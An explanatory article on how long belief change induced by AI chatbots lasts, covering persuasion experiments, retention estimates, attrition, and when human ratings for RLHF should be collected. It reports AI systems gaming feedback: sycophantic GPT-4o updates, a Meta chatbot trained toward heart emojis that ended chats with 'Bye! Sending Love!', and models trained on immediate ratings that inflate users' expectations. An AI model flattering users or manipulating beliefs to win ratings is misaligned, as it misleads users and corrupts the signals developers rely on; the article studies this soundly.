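# How long AI-induced belief change lasts, and when people should rate AI outputs

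## Belief change, follow-ups and human ratings

AI-induced belief change is a shift in what a person thinks is true or favours after reading text from an AI system or talking with one. Researchers measure it in randomised experiments, now mostly with chatbots built on large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Some teams survey the same participants again days or months later. These follow-ups show that some changes last for months while others mostly fade.

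AI developers collect human ratings by asking people which of two answers they prefer, or how good a single answer is. They use the ratings to train models and to choose which version to release. People usually rate an answer right after reading it. This timing is a concern because an answer can change the reader's beliefs, and the change is usually largest right afterwards. Anyone who collects ratings therefore has to decide whether to ask immediately, after a delay, or only once the rater has seen how things turned out.

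### How a persuasion experiment works

Take an invented example. A thousand people read the statement "Cities should charge drivers to enter the centre" and mark their agreement from 0 to 100. A computer picks half of them at random to chat with an AI system that argues for the charge. The other half, the control group, chat with the same system about cooking. Then everyone marks the statement again. Suppose the first group's average climbs from 48 to 59 and the control group's from 48 to 50. The persuasion effect is the gap between the groups after the conversation:

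59 − 50 = 9 points

People who had the conversation moved 11 points. The control group moved 2 points without hearing any argument, because people reread the question, think again, or click a slightly different spot on the scale. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average at the start, so the 9-point difference between them comes from the conversation.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments on this plan with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants scored their agreement with statements about one issue, talked for about nine minutes on average with a model instructed to persuade them, and immediately scored the same statements again. The average conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points relative to the control group, and by 15.2 points among people who initially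 disagreed.

These effects are averages over groups. A nine-point effect could mean that everyone shifted by nine points, or that most people didn't shift and a minority changed their minds completely.

### Belief, attitude and behaviour

A belief is about what is true, for example that the charge would cut traffic. An attitude is whether a person favours something, such as the charge. Behaviour is what the person does, such as signing a petition for it. Someone can believe the charge would cut traffic and still oppose it because of the cost, and many supporters never sign a petition.

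Experiments can find quite different effects on the three. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models urge 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions, while a control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. Signing required going to a separate website and entering a name and email address. The conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in the other. They also raised support for the petitions, but the versions of the AI that shifted attitudes most were not the ones that won most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 experimental conditions in the first study and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second, and neither differed reliably from zero.

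Fifteen and eight data points are few, and the eight strategies all produced similar numbers of signatures, so a correlation would be hard to detect. A comparison of instructions in the same work is more informative. Telling the models to argue with facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, against 0.07 under other instructions, but signing rose by about the same amount either way. Attitudes also shifted mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did.

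Attitudes can still be a useful guide to action. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI was better than professional canvassers both at changing attitudes and at getting people to give to charity. A system that is generally good at persuading may well be good at both. But the technique that changes attitudes most won't necessarily change behavior most. As Hackenburg and colleagues point out, most of what researchers know about AI persuasion concerns attitudes. Developers who worry about bad advice, however, usually worry about what users will do.

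### How ratings train and test AI systems

Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) learns the goal from people's judgements. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace its modern form to work from 2011 on learning from comparisons between behaviours. The machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert describes the usual method for language models in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Developers start with a model that can already follow instructions, collect human preferences between its answers, and then train it to produce answers that people would prefer.

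Raters can score a single answer, say from 1 to 5, or compare two answers and mark which is better and perhaps by how much. Developers mostly train on comparisons. Many products also collect a thumbs-up or thumbs-down from ordinary users.

People cannot rate every answer that a model writes during training, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict their ratings. It gives each answer a number, R. The standard formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model, turns two such numbers into the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

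P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

If the reward model gives answers A and B equal scores, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is 50%. If A leads by one, it is about 73%, and if A leads by two, about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the raters' choices. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Any habit the raters share, such as a preference for confident prose, can therefore affect the reward model and, through it, answers that no human rated.

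RLHF is now only one part of training. Lambert describes a separate stage that trains models on problems with checkable answers, and AI systems now supply many of the preference judgements that people once gave. Human ratings matter most where answers can't be checked automatically, as with much everyday advice.

Thumbs-up ratings also matter in testing. Before a release, a developer may run an A/B test, showing some users the old model and others the new one, and compare the thumbs-up rates.

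Ratings are worth collecting because people can often recognise a better answer even when they could not have written it. But ratings are a proxy for quality, since people also reward other things, such as flattery, length and a cheerful tone. While a model is poor, improving its answers may be the easiest way to raise its ratings. Once training has made the easy improvements, appealing to those other preferences becomes relatively easier, and ratings can keep rising while quality falls. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

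*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a reward model to predict when users of its chatbot would react to a reply with a heart emoji. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in how often users left hearts. The team then trained chatbots partly on that score. Users left 9.7% more hearts when the score had a small weight in training, and 28% more when the weight was three times as large. Helpfulness scores fell as the weight increased, and safety scores also fell. When the team pushed the training too far, the chatbot ended conversations with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" The reward model correctly predicted that users would leave hearts on warm goodbyes, but the team's training treated a heart as a sign of a good answer, which it often wasn't.

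OpenAI ran into a related problem on a much larger scale. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a training signal. A few expert testers thought the new model felt slightly off, but users in the A/B test seemed to like it, and OpenAI relied on the users' response. OpenAI blamed several changes acting together and said the thumbs data had likely contributed, so the episode doesn't isolate the effect of user ratings. The company's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was partly that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", and it promised to give long-term satisfaction heavy weight.

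Controlled experiments also find that people like being agreed with. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality than non-sycophantic ones, both when they read hypothetical exchanges and when they chatted live. They also trusted the sycophantic model more.

### Immediate, delayed and hindsight ratings

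Suppose a student asks a chatbot which laptop to buy for editing video. The chatbot recommends one, explains why, and adds that the battery will last a full day of lectures.

The student reads this and gives it five stars, which is an immediate rating. A week later, she rereads the answer and gives it four, which is a delayed rating. She hasn't bought anything or looked anything up in the meantime, so only her own mind can have changed. Then she buys the laptop, and after a month the battery runs out by early afternoon. She now gives the advice two stars. This is a hindsight rating, because she knows how acting on the advice turned out.

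A hindsight rating differs from a delayed rating in that the rater has information about the outcome, regardless of how much time has passed. If she had bought the laptop on the first day, her rating a week later would already have been a hindsight rating. An experimenter can also get a hindsight rating minutes after the conversation by describing a simulated outcome to the rater first.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) explains why this difference matters for training. When the student gives the chatbot five stars, she is judging its prose but also predicting how the laptop will perform, and her prediction is based partly on what the chatbot has just told her. A chatbot can therefore get a higher immediate rating by recommending a better laptop or by making her expect more of the same one. The second method stops working if she rates the chatbot after using the laptop, because raising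 her expectations doesn't make the battery last longer.

The researchers trained models on simulated shopping advice for products including laptops, with a language model playing the customers. Training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction but lowered true utility. True utility measured how well the purchase met the customer's stated needs and was scored separately from satisfaction.

A delayed rating falls between the other two. If the student waits a week, her enthusiasm may cool, and she has time to think of objections. But if she still believes what the chatbot said about the battery, her second rating will be based on the same bad forecast as her first. So how much a delay alone can help depends partly on how long the belief lasts.

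### Agreement with a claim and approval of an answer

Hackenburg and colleagues had participants answer the opinion questions again immediately after talking with the AI, then rate the conversation in the same sitting. Participants therefore rated the conversation while any effect on their opinions was still fresh. Immediate ratings in ordinary product testing are also collected at this point.

The persuasion effect may not inflate the rating, so the rating may not fall as the effect fades. Persuasion experiments measure whether people agree with a claim, whereas ratings measure whether they approve of an answer. Someone can admire a clear case for a road charge and still oppose it, or come to support the charge while finding the chatbot long-winded and smug. A flattering answer may win approval without changing any opinion, since it repeats what the user already thought.

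There is some reason to think that approval and attitude change often move together. In their petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues asked people how much they had learned from the conversation. The versions of the AI that scored higher on this question also tended to shift attitudes more, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85 in the two studies. People made this judgement just after the conversation ended, though feeling that one has learned something is not the same as approving of an answer. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) also recounts an experiment in which agreeable chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and the participants rated the replies as better. Approval and attitude change rose together in that experiment, but it doesn't show that one caused the other.

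Other evidence points the opposite way. Researchers have long asked whether the messages people call persuasive actually persuade. A review of the field, *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), describes the link as relatively weak. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites charity experiments in which changing a chatbot's emotional language and personality altered how much people trusted it but did not consistently change how much they gave.

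The dispute depends partly on whether people or advertisements are being compared. The people who rate an advertisement as persuasive may be the ones it persuaded, but critics of self-reported persuasiveness argue that the advertisement with the highest average rating may not persuade the most people. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* cites in response newer randomised studies that followed people over time. In one, anti-vaping advertisements that viewers had found more persuasive led to less openness to vaping much later. Even these favourable studies, though, concern how persuasive a message seems, which is closer to belief change than a general rating of an answer's quality is.

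Most persuasion experiments instruct the AI to argue for one side, while an assistant that recommends a laptop usually has no such instruction. A rater who compares two answers that both praise the same laptop may also end up liking the laptop more without preferring either answer. So if half of a belief change has gone by a one-month follow-up, ratings of the conversation would not necessarily have dropped by half, or at all.

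## How to measure whether a belief change lasts

The invented road-charge experiment ended a few minutes after the conversations did. Its nine-point effect might last for years or be gone by the weekend, and the only way to find out is to ask the same people again. A follow-up study begins as that experiment did, with random assignment and the same question before and after the conversation, and then adds three steps:

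1. After a fixed delay, invite everyone back, including the control group and the people whose opinion did not move.
2. Ask the same questions, in the same words and on the same scale.
3. Compare the groups that the random assignment created.

The follow-up has to include the control group because events during the delay can also change opinions. If the city announces a new tram line, support for the charge may rise in both groups, and only the difference between them measures the conversation's effect. It also has to include people whose opinions didn't change, since selecting people by how much they changed biases the comparison. Some of those with the largest changes clicked too high on the second rating, and their ratings will drop at the follow-up even if the conversation's effect hasn't faded.

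Studies now commonly ask people the same question before and after trying to persuade them. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* used the same three policy questions before and after its persuasive treatments, following recent work on method in political science. People's initial views differ widely, and measuring them allows researchers to remove most of that variation from the comparison.

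### Calculating retention

Retention is the share of the persuasion effect that remains:

retention = persuasion effect at follow-up / persuasion effect immediately afterwards

Right after the conversations, the group that discussed the road charge averaged 59 and the control group 50. Suppose that a month later the averages are 54 and 51. The effect has fallen from nine points to three, so retention is 3/9, or 33%. Without the control group, retention would appear to be 55%, because the first group rose 11 points, from 48 to 59, and kept six of them.

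Retention can be low even when the persuaded people keep their new view, because the control group can move too. If the persuaded group stays at 59 and the control group rises to 56, retention is also 33%. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which an AI corrected misconceptions about psychology. Two months later, the gap between the groups had shrunk, mostly because the comparison group had moved.

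The immediate and follow-up effects in the formula must come from the same people. Suppose half the participants move three points and return for the follow-up, while the other half move 15 points and don't return. The average immediate effect is nine points. If those who return keep their full three-point change, dividing three by nine gives a retention of 33%, even though their actual retention is 100%. The ten-month re-contact study in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* avoids this error by estimating both effects from the conversations whose participants were re-surveyed.

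### The 2024 election experiment

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of this kind from the 2024 US presidential campaign. Participants marked their preference on a scale from 0 (strongly for Kamala Harris) to 100 (strongly for Donald Trump) and said how likely they were to vote. Each then wrote about a policy issue or a personal quality that mattered to them in a president. A chatbot randomly assigned to argue for Harris or Trump discussed that subject with them for three rounds of messages, which took about eight minutes. Participants then gave their preference and likelihood of voting again. In all, 2,306 people finished the study.

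The experiment had no neutral control group. The persuasion effect is the gap between people who talked with the pro-Trump chatbot and people who talked with the pro-Harris one, which was 2.88 points (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 3.7). Since the two chatbots pushed in opposite directions, the average effect of one chatbot compared with a neutral conversation would be about half that. This is far below the roughly nine points that Hackenburg and colleagues found on British policy issues, perhaps because most Americans already knew a lot about Trump.

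An effect this small would have been hard to detect if people had not been asked their preference beforehand. The statistical model accounted for 94% of the variation in their later answers, and nearly all of that was due to initial preference. By a rough calculation, the margin of error would have been about four times as wide without the initial question, and the effect would not have been statistically significant.

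More than a month later, 1,936 of the participants (84%) answered the questions again. One referee put the gap at 41 days in the published reviews of the article, then titled *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*. The researchers replied that they debriefed everyone before the election to avoid influencing real votes. The debriefing told participants that the chatbot had instructions to persuade them and that its messages were not impartial advice. Such a warning is ethical, but if it comes before a follow-up, it may undo some of the persuasion, and the follow-up would then measure the warning's effect as well as natural fading.

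### Two estimates of what remained

The obvious way to analyse the follow-up is to compare the two randomised groups again, as Lin and colleagues did. The gap in candidate preference was 26% of its original size, well under one point on the scale. It was not statistically significant, so chance alone could easily have produced it.

Their main analysis was different. Call a person's answer before the conversation t0, the answer right after it t1, and the answer at the follow-up t2. They fitted this equation across all the returning participants:

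t2 − t0 = a + b × (t1 − t0) + c × t0

The number b is the share of a person's immediate change that typically remains later. It is 1 if everyone keeps their whole change and 0 if immediate changes are unrelated to later ones. For candidate preference, b was 0.34 (confidence interval 0.23 to 0.44), which is the source of the published finding that about a third of the effect lasted.

The two methods give these results for each outcome:

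| Outcome | Regression on immediate change | Direct comparison of the groups |
|---|---|---|
| Preference between the candidates | 34% | 26%, not significant |
| Likelihood of voting, Harris supporters | 39% | 42%, not significant |
| Likelihood of voting, Trump supporters | 44% | 36%, not significant |
| Would vote for Harris | 50% | about 97%, significant |
| Would vote for Trump | 63% | about 2%, not significant |

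The last two direct figures divide the gap at follow-up by the immediate effect in the full sample.

Lin and colleagues' main argument for the regression is that it has more statistical power, meaning it is more likely to detect a real effect. They simulated 400 kinds of experiment in which part of the initial effect always lasted until follow-up. The direct comparison found a significant effect at follow-up in 41% of them, and the regression in 85%. They also registered the regression before collecting the data and added the direct comparison later, so they can't have chosen the regression because it gave a more favorable result.

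But the regression gets its extra power by assuming that the changes the chatbots caused last as well as other changes. The equation leaves out which chatbot each person was assigned, so b describes all the changes between people's first and second answers, whatever caused them. It equals the retention of the persuasion effect only if the assumption holds. In the simulations it held by construction, because the treatment caused every immediate change. In the real data, the average difference between the two chatbots accounts for only about 2% of the variation in immediate change, by a rough calculation from the published figures. The other 98% includes individual reactions to the chatbots, but also changes they didn't cause, such as second thoughts and careless clicks.

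Careless clicks can look like belief change that partly lasts. A voter whose real position is 60 throughout might click 57 by mistake the first time and 60 on both later occasions. She then seems to have moved three points and kept all three. If she slips on the second occasion instead, giving 60, 63 and 60, she seems to have moved three points and lost them. If both kinds of slip are equally common and equally large, the regression gives a b of about 0.5, although no one has changed their mind. Including t0 in the equation does not fix this, because t0 is the answer that contains the slip.

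Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis is correlational, but argue that an outside influence is unlikely to have changed people's views during an eight-minute conversation and then persisted for a month. That is reasonable for real influences, but a slip in the first answer could look like a lasting change without any outside influence. So the 0.34 alone is weak evidence that the persuasion itself lasted. The direct comparison doesn't have this weakness, since random assignment makes slips equally common in both groups. On the three outcomes where it wasn't wildly erratic, it roughly agrees with the regression, which is mildly reassuring. A third is a fair guess at how much of the persuasion remained, but that estimate is much less certain than the interval of 23% to 44% suggests.

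The two methods also measure slightly different things. A conversation might have no immediate effect but start someone thinking, so that their opinion shifts weeks later. The direct comparison would count this "sleeper effect", but the regression would ignore it. Lin and colleagues intended this because they wanted to know what became of the initial change. The direct comparison is the better guide for someone deciding whether to wait a month before collecting ratings, because they need to know how much the AI still influences opinions by then, including through delayed effects.

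In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, the commentary that *Nature* published alongside the article, Vargiu and Nai (2025) reported that roughly one-third of the effect persisted. They did not mention the non-significant comparison, so readers would not have known that there was a choice. Both had refereed the article. In their review, they wrote that the simulation-based modelling was more advanced than they were comfortable evaluating fully, and suggested that a specialist look at it.

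### When people do not come back

Attrition shrinks the sample. It can also make the groups different from each other, which undoes the benefit of random assignment. For example, if the people who ignore the second invitation are the ones the chatbot annoyed, the chatbot will look more persuasive than it was.

Researchers can first check whether the groups returned at the same rate. In the election experiment, 84.3% of the pro-Harris group and 83.6% of the pro-Trump group came back, which is reassuring. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues had a harder case, with return rates of 80% and 88% in different groups. Even when the rates are equal, the people who return may differ between groups. For example, the pro-Harris chatbot might drive away irritable Trump supporters while the pro-Trump chatbot drives away just as many irritable Harris supporters. Lin and colleagues therefore compared the returners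 in the two groups on more than 20 characteristics and found them closely matched, though this check can't cover characteristics that the survey didn't ask about.

In small studies, comparing the people who dropped out with those who returned has little value. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) followed up 53 people after about two weeks, and 47 returned. The six who dropped out had given similar initial ratings to the rest (p = 0.90), but with so few dropouts, the test could have detected only a very large difference.

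Even when the two groups lose the same kinds of people, those who leave may differ from those who stay. Lin and colleagues' figures suggest that this happened in their study. They report that 0.82 points, or 34% of the immediate effect, remained among returners. That implies an immediate effect of about 2.4 points among returners, compared with 2.88 in the full sample, so the people who left had probably moved more than average. Dividing 0.82 by the full-sample effect would have given 28% instead of 34%.

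The simplest way to deal with the missing answers is to replace each one with the person's answer from before the conversation, which assumes that the persuasion wore off completely in everyone who left. In the road-charge example, if 84% return and the gap among them is three points, the gap across everyone becomes 0.84 × 3, or about 2.5 points. When Lin and colleagues did this, their regression estimate for candidate preference fell from 34% to 25%. They call the assumption very conservative, and it is, unless some of the people who left had turned against the view the chatbot argued for.

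Researchers can also reweight the participants who return, as Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues did. This means using data from the first survey to estimate each person's probability of returning, then weighting each returner by the inverse of that probability. If half of the younger participants came back, each of them counts twice, to stand in for someone who didn't. This assumes that the younger people who stayed away resemble those who returned, so it fails if they stayed away because of something the survey didn't measure, such as how much they disliked the chatbot.

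Researchers can avoid guessing what the missing people think by calculating bounds, which are the smallest and largest effects that the missing answers could allow, but this gives a less precise answer. Suppose again that 84% of each group returns, with averages of 54 in the persuaded group and 51 in the control group. If every missing person in the persuaded group would have answered 0 and every missing person in the control group 100, the effect would be about −13.5 points. With the extremes reversed, it would be about 18.5. This range is too wide to be useful, so researchers usually add a mild assumption to narrow it.

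One such assumption is that being in a particular group could only have made people more likely to return. If 88% of that group returns and 80% of the other does, about one in eleven returners in the first group would not have returned if they had been in the second. The researcher can't identify these people, so he or she removes the highest eleventh of the first group's answers and calculates the effect, then repeats the calculation with the lowest eleventh removed instead. The two results are bounds on the effect among people who would have returned whichever group they were in.

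### Careless answers and obliging answers

Some survey participants click without reading, and some are bots. The first study in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), which tested warnings about persuasive AI, excluded 312 of its 2,361 recruits (13%) because they failed attention and bot checks that the researchers had specified in advance. Excluding people is safest before random assignment, because doing it afterwards can unbalance the groups, just as attrition does.

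Random clicking makes an effect look smaller, because people who don't read the question answer alike in both groups. If 10% of answers are random, a ten-point effect shows up as nine points. Measured retention is still correct if random answers are equally common in both surveys, because they shrink both effects by the same proportion. But if the share of random answers rises to 25% in the follow-up, perhaps because people rush through a survey they have seen before, the ten-point effect shows up as 7.5 points, and measured retention is 83% even though the effect hasn't faded.

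Other participants pay attention but try to give the answer they think the researcher wants, which is easy to guess in most persuasion experiments. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release about the election experiment, reports that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. But Lin and colleagues say they told participants that the AI was neutral and that the purpose was to see how humans and AI interact. Even so, someone who had just read several messages praising one candidate may well have guessed the real purpose.

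Comparing the two groups doesn't cancel out politeness, because polite participants will move toward whichever candidate their chatbot favoured. Politeness can also make retention look too low. Suppose it accounts for three points of a nine-point effect. A month later, people have forgotten which side the chatbot took, so only the other six points remain. Measured retention is 67%, even though none of the real belief change has faded. It can look too high if people remember their earlier answer and repeat it to seem consistent. Both problems are less likely to affect a real action, such as signing a petition under one's own name, than a rating on a scale.

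### How many people a follow-up needs

Many studies of AI persuasion measure opinions at the end of the conversation and do not check them again later. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), for example, notes that its effects may decay and leaves follow-ups to future research. It is hard to say how many other studies do the same. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and classified them by features such as AI model, subject and message length, but not by when researchers measured opinions.

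Cost is one likely reason for stopping early. The margin of error in a comparison of two groups shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people. If a follow-up is to have the same power as the immediate measurement, the sample must therefore grow like this:

participants needed at follow-up = participants needed immediately / retention²

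If one third of the effect remains, the follow-up needs 9 times as many people. If 14% remains, as *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* found for AI in its ten-month study, it needs about 51 times as many. The figures below apply this to the election experiment, using its immediate effect of 2.88 points, its margin of error, and the usual target of an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

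| Retention | Sample multiplied by | Returning participants needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | about 420 |
| 50% | 4 | about 1,700 |
| 33% | 9 | about 3,800 |
| 14% | 51 | about 21,400 |

These sample sizes are too low. A person's first answer surely predicts their opinion less well after a month than after eight minutes, but the calculation treats the two as equal. The sample sizes also count only the people who return, so at a return rate of 84%, a study that needs 3,800 returning participants must start with about 4,500.

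In the election experiment, 1,936 participants returned for the follow-up. This was over four times the number needed to detect the immediate effect, but only half the number needed to detect an effect one-third as large. If a third of the effect survived, the direct comparison had at best an even chance of detecting it. The nonsignificant result is therefore unsurprising whether the effect shrank to a third or disappeared.

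Smaller studies are less able to detect an effect that has faded. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* had 47 participants and calculated that it needed at least 35 to detect an effect of half a standard deviation. If that effect had faded to a third of its size, the study would have needed about 315. When a study this small reports a lasting effect, the estimate is often too high, because only a large estimate could have reached significance.

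The confidence interval is therefore more useful than the significance test. Lin and colleagues found that the effect on the share of people who would vote for Trump was 2.2 percentage points immediately and 0.04 at follow-up. The interval at follow-up ran from −2.55 to 2.64, so the data don't show that the effect vanished. They are compatible with the whole effect lasting, and also with an equally large effect in the opposite direction.

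A follow-up that finds no fading needs the same scrutiny. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) tested whether talking with an AI could make people more willing to accept that they might be wrong. Among 400 participants, the effect was 0.187 points on the study's scale both immediately and after 14 days, and the reported retention was 1.02. The researchers rightly tested the drop between the two surveys directly and found none, but their interval for it includes drops of up to 0.091 points, about half of the original effect.

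## How long corrections of false beliefs last

The best-known evidence that an AI conversation can change minds for months comes from people who believed conspiracy theories, beliefs that many psychologists thought argument could hardly change. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, *Science*, September 2024) reported that eight minutes with a chatbot weakened these beliefs by about a fifth, and that they were still that much weaker two months later. In 2026, the researchers corrected errors in the data. The main finding still held, but the two-month result is based on far fewer people than the immediate result.

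### The conspiracy experiments

In Study 1, the first of the two main experiments, the researchers asked participants to describe a conspiracy theory they found credible and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model from OpenAI, summarized each answer in one sentence, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers kept only people who had in fact described a conspiracy theory and rated it at 50 or above.

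They then randomly assigned 60% of these believers to discuss the theory with GPT-4 Turbo. The model was given each person's explanation and rating and told to persuade them that the theory was wrong. Its replies were often hundreds of words long and addressed the evidence the participant had given. The other 40% had the same kind of conversation about American healthcare, firefighters, or whether cats make better companions than dogs. After three rounds, everyone again rated the sentence they had rated before the conversation.

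Average belief fell by 1% in the control group and by 21% among people who had discussed their theory, so careless first ratings explain little of the drop. The persuasion effect was 16.8 points (95% confidence interval 13.8 to 19.7). About 27% of the people who discussed their theory ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the controls. Study 2 repeated the experiment with a less leading opening question and found an effect of 12.3 points. The published figure of "about 20%" is a relative fall, such as a drop from 80 to 64.

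Only Study 1 had follow-ups, in which participants rated the same sentence again after ten days and after two months. Compared with the rating right after the conversation, average belief had changed by 0.6 points at ten days and by 0.03 points at two months (confidence interval −2.2 to 2.3). If the control group's belief also held steady, this interval excludes a loss of more than about a seventh of the original effect. Retention was therefore close to 100%, compared with about a third in the election experiment.

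By two months, 529 participants remained, and about 32% of each group had dropped out. Among people who had discussed their theory, those who left had started with much the same beliefs as those who stayed. The researchers also recalculated the effect assuming that everyone missing had returned to their original belief, and it was still 12.7 points, but that calculation counted only 14% of people as missing. If every two-month dropout had returned to their original belief, about two-thirds of the effect would have lasted (roughly 0.68 × 16.8, or 11 points).

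The conversations also weakened beliefs that participants hadn't discussed. Study 1 participants rated 15 well-known conspiracy theories, such as claims about the moon landing, before and after the conversation. For theories that a participant had believed but not discussed, belief fell by 9.4 points in the treated group and 3.3 in the control group, a gap of about 6.1 points. Two months later the gap was 5.3 points, about 88% of its original size. This compares the randomised groups directly, so it doesn't depend on the control group's beliefs staying the same.

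Study 2 measured intentions immediately after the conversation. People who had discussed their theory were more willing to unfollow social media accounts that promoted it and to ignore or argue with its believers. Their willingness to join a protest supporting the theory did not fall reliably, perhaps because few had wanted to join one in the first place.

The researchers also tried to measure action by inviting participants to sign petitions against their own theories. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the petitions, which often failed to oppose the theory. One participant who thought the government was hiding aliens got a petition demanding more government openness about aliens. A majority of raters judged only about half of the petitions to oppose the theory, so the researchers dropped the measure. The experiments therefore don't show whether anyone acted differently, on the day or later.

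### The 2026 correction

In June 2026, *Science* issued an expression of concern about the 2024 article, a notice that warns readers of possible problems while a journal looks into them. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* describes two problems that made some of the article's figures hard to reproduce. The researchers' analysis had not applied the screening criteria as the article described, and an error in merging code had added extra rows to the public dataset. The researchers gave *Science* a corrected analysis and reported that its results matched the original ones in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. Costello told Retraction Watch that none of the findings or conclusions would change (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

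The accepted manuscript reports 774 analysed participants in Study 1 and 1,553 in Study 2, a total of 2,327, but the abstract gives the number of believers as 2,190.

In September 2026 the researchers posted corrected data in the study's archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. The corrected samples are 748 people in Study 1, 3% fewer than in the manuscript, and 1,346 in Study 2, 13% fewer. Of these 2,094 people, 2,044 rated their belief both before and after the conversation. The follow-ups were part of Study 1, so the correction affected the evidence for persistence less than the other evidence.

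In the archive's revised abstract, the fall is still about 20% and the effect still remains after two months. The correction kept the original rules about whom to include in the follow-up analysis. More precise figures, such as the 16.8 points and the two-month change of 0.03, predate the correction, so their decimals deserve little weight. If a few badly handled rows, all in one group, had produced a false result, the effect would have shrunk or disappeared when the researchers removed them.

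### Which replications tested persistence

Correcting an analysis doesn't show that the result would appear again in a new sample. The immediate effect has appeared again in new samples. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist who was not involved in the original work, told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College. He did not mention contacting participants later to check whether the effect lasted.

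*Debunkbot Analysis* (Dollman, 2025) uses data from a public website where anyone could argue with the chatbot. About 61% of the visitors who completed a conversation became less certain of their theory, 23% didn't change and 17% became more certain, but nobody surveyed them again later. This is weak evidence, since there was no control group and the site invited people to test their beliefs against an AI. The visitors were also unusually educated, and 68% of those who gave a party preference leaned Democratic.

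The most informative replication, by the original team, is *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), which reports two experiments with 2,193 US adults. The second used a newer model, GPT-5.2, and included a control group. Belief fell by 14.6 points among people who discussed their theory and by 1.4 points among controls, which is close to the original results. But the researchers measured belief only right after the conversation, and they cite the 2024 follow-up as evidence that the effect lasts.

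*Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, offers some further support. The participants were 1,224 US adults who endorsed such a theory. Some discussed it with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the rest were in one of two control conditions. The discussions substantially reduced belief, and people who had started with an unfavourable view of Jews became more favourable. ADL, the anti-hate organisation that supported the study, calls the reduction durable, which could mean that the full effect lasted or that just enough remained to detect.

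The immediate effect is therefore about as well established as anything in research on AI persuasion. The finding that nearly 100% of the effect remained after two months comes from one experiment with 529 people. The measurement was good, with a control group, similar dropout in both groups, and plenty of people for an effect this large. Still, first estimates of striking effects tend to be too high, and a second team could easily find that only 70% remained.

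### Follow-ups about a different event

Another set of experiments resembles the missing replication. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot could debunk conspiracy theories within days of an event, when little was known about it. The first experiment began three days after a gunman shot at Donald Trump in July 2024. Of its 789 participants, 472 held a conspiratorial view of the shooting. The second, with 1,042 believers, took place about a week after the political activist Charlie Kirk was killed in September 2025.

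In each experiment, one group discussed their theory with a chatbot that argued against it, a second read a list of 15 fact-checked points about the event, and a third debated cats and dogs with a chatbot. Compared with the cats-and-dogs group, people who discussed their theory lowered their belief by 7.0 points in the Trump experiment and 7.5 in the Kirk experiment.

The researchers contacted participants again, but asked about a different event. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, a gunman hid on Trump's property, and prosecutors later charged him with attempted assassination. The follow-up asked whether only a few powerful people would ever know the truth about this second incident, and whether that truth would stay hidden from most people. The odds of giving the conspiratorial answer were about half as large among participants who had discussed their theory about the first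 shooting (odds ratios of 0.52 and 0.48).

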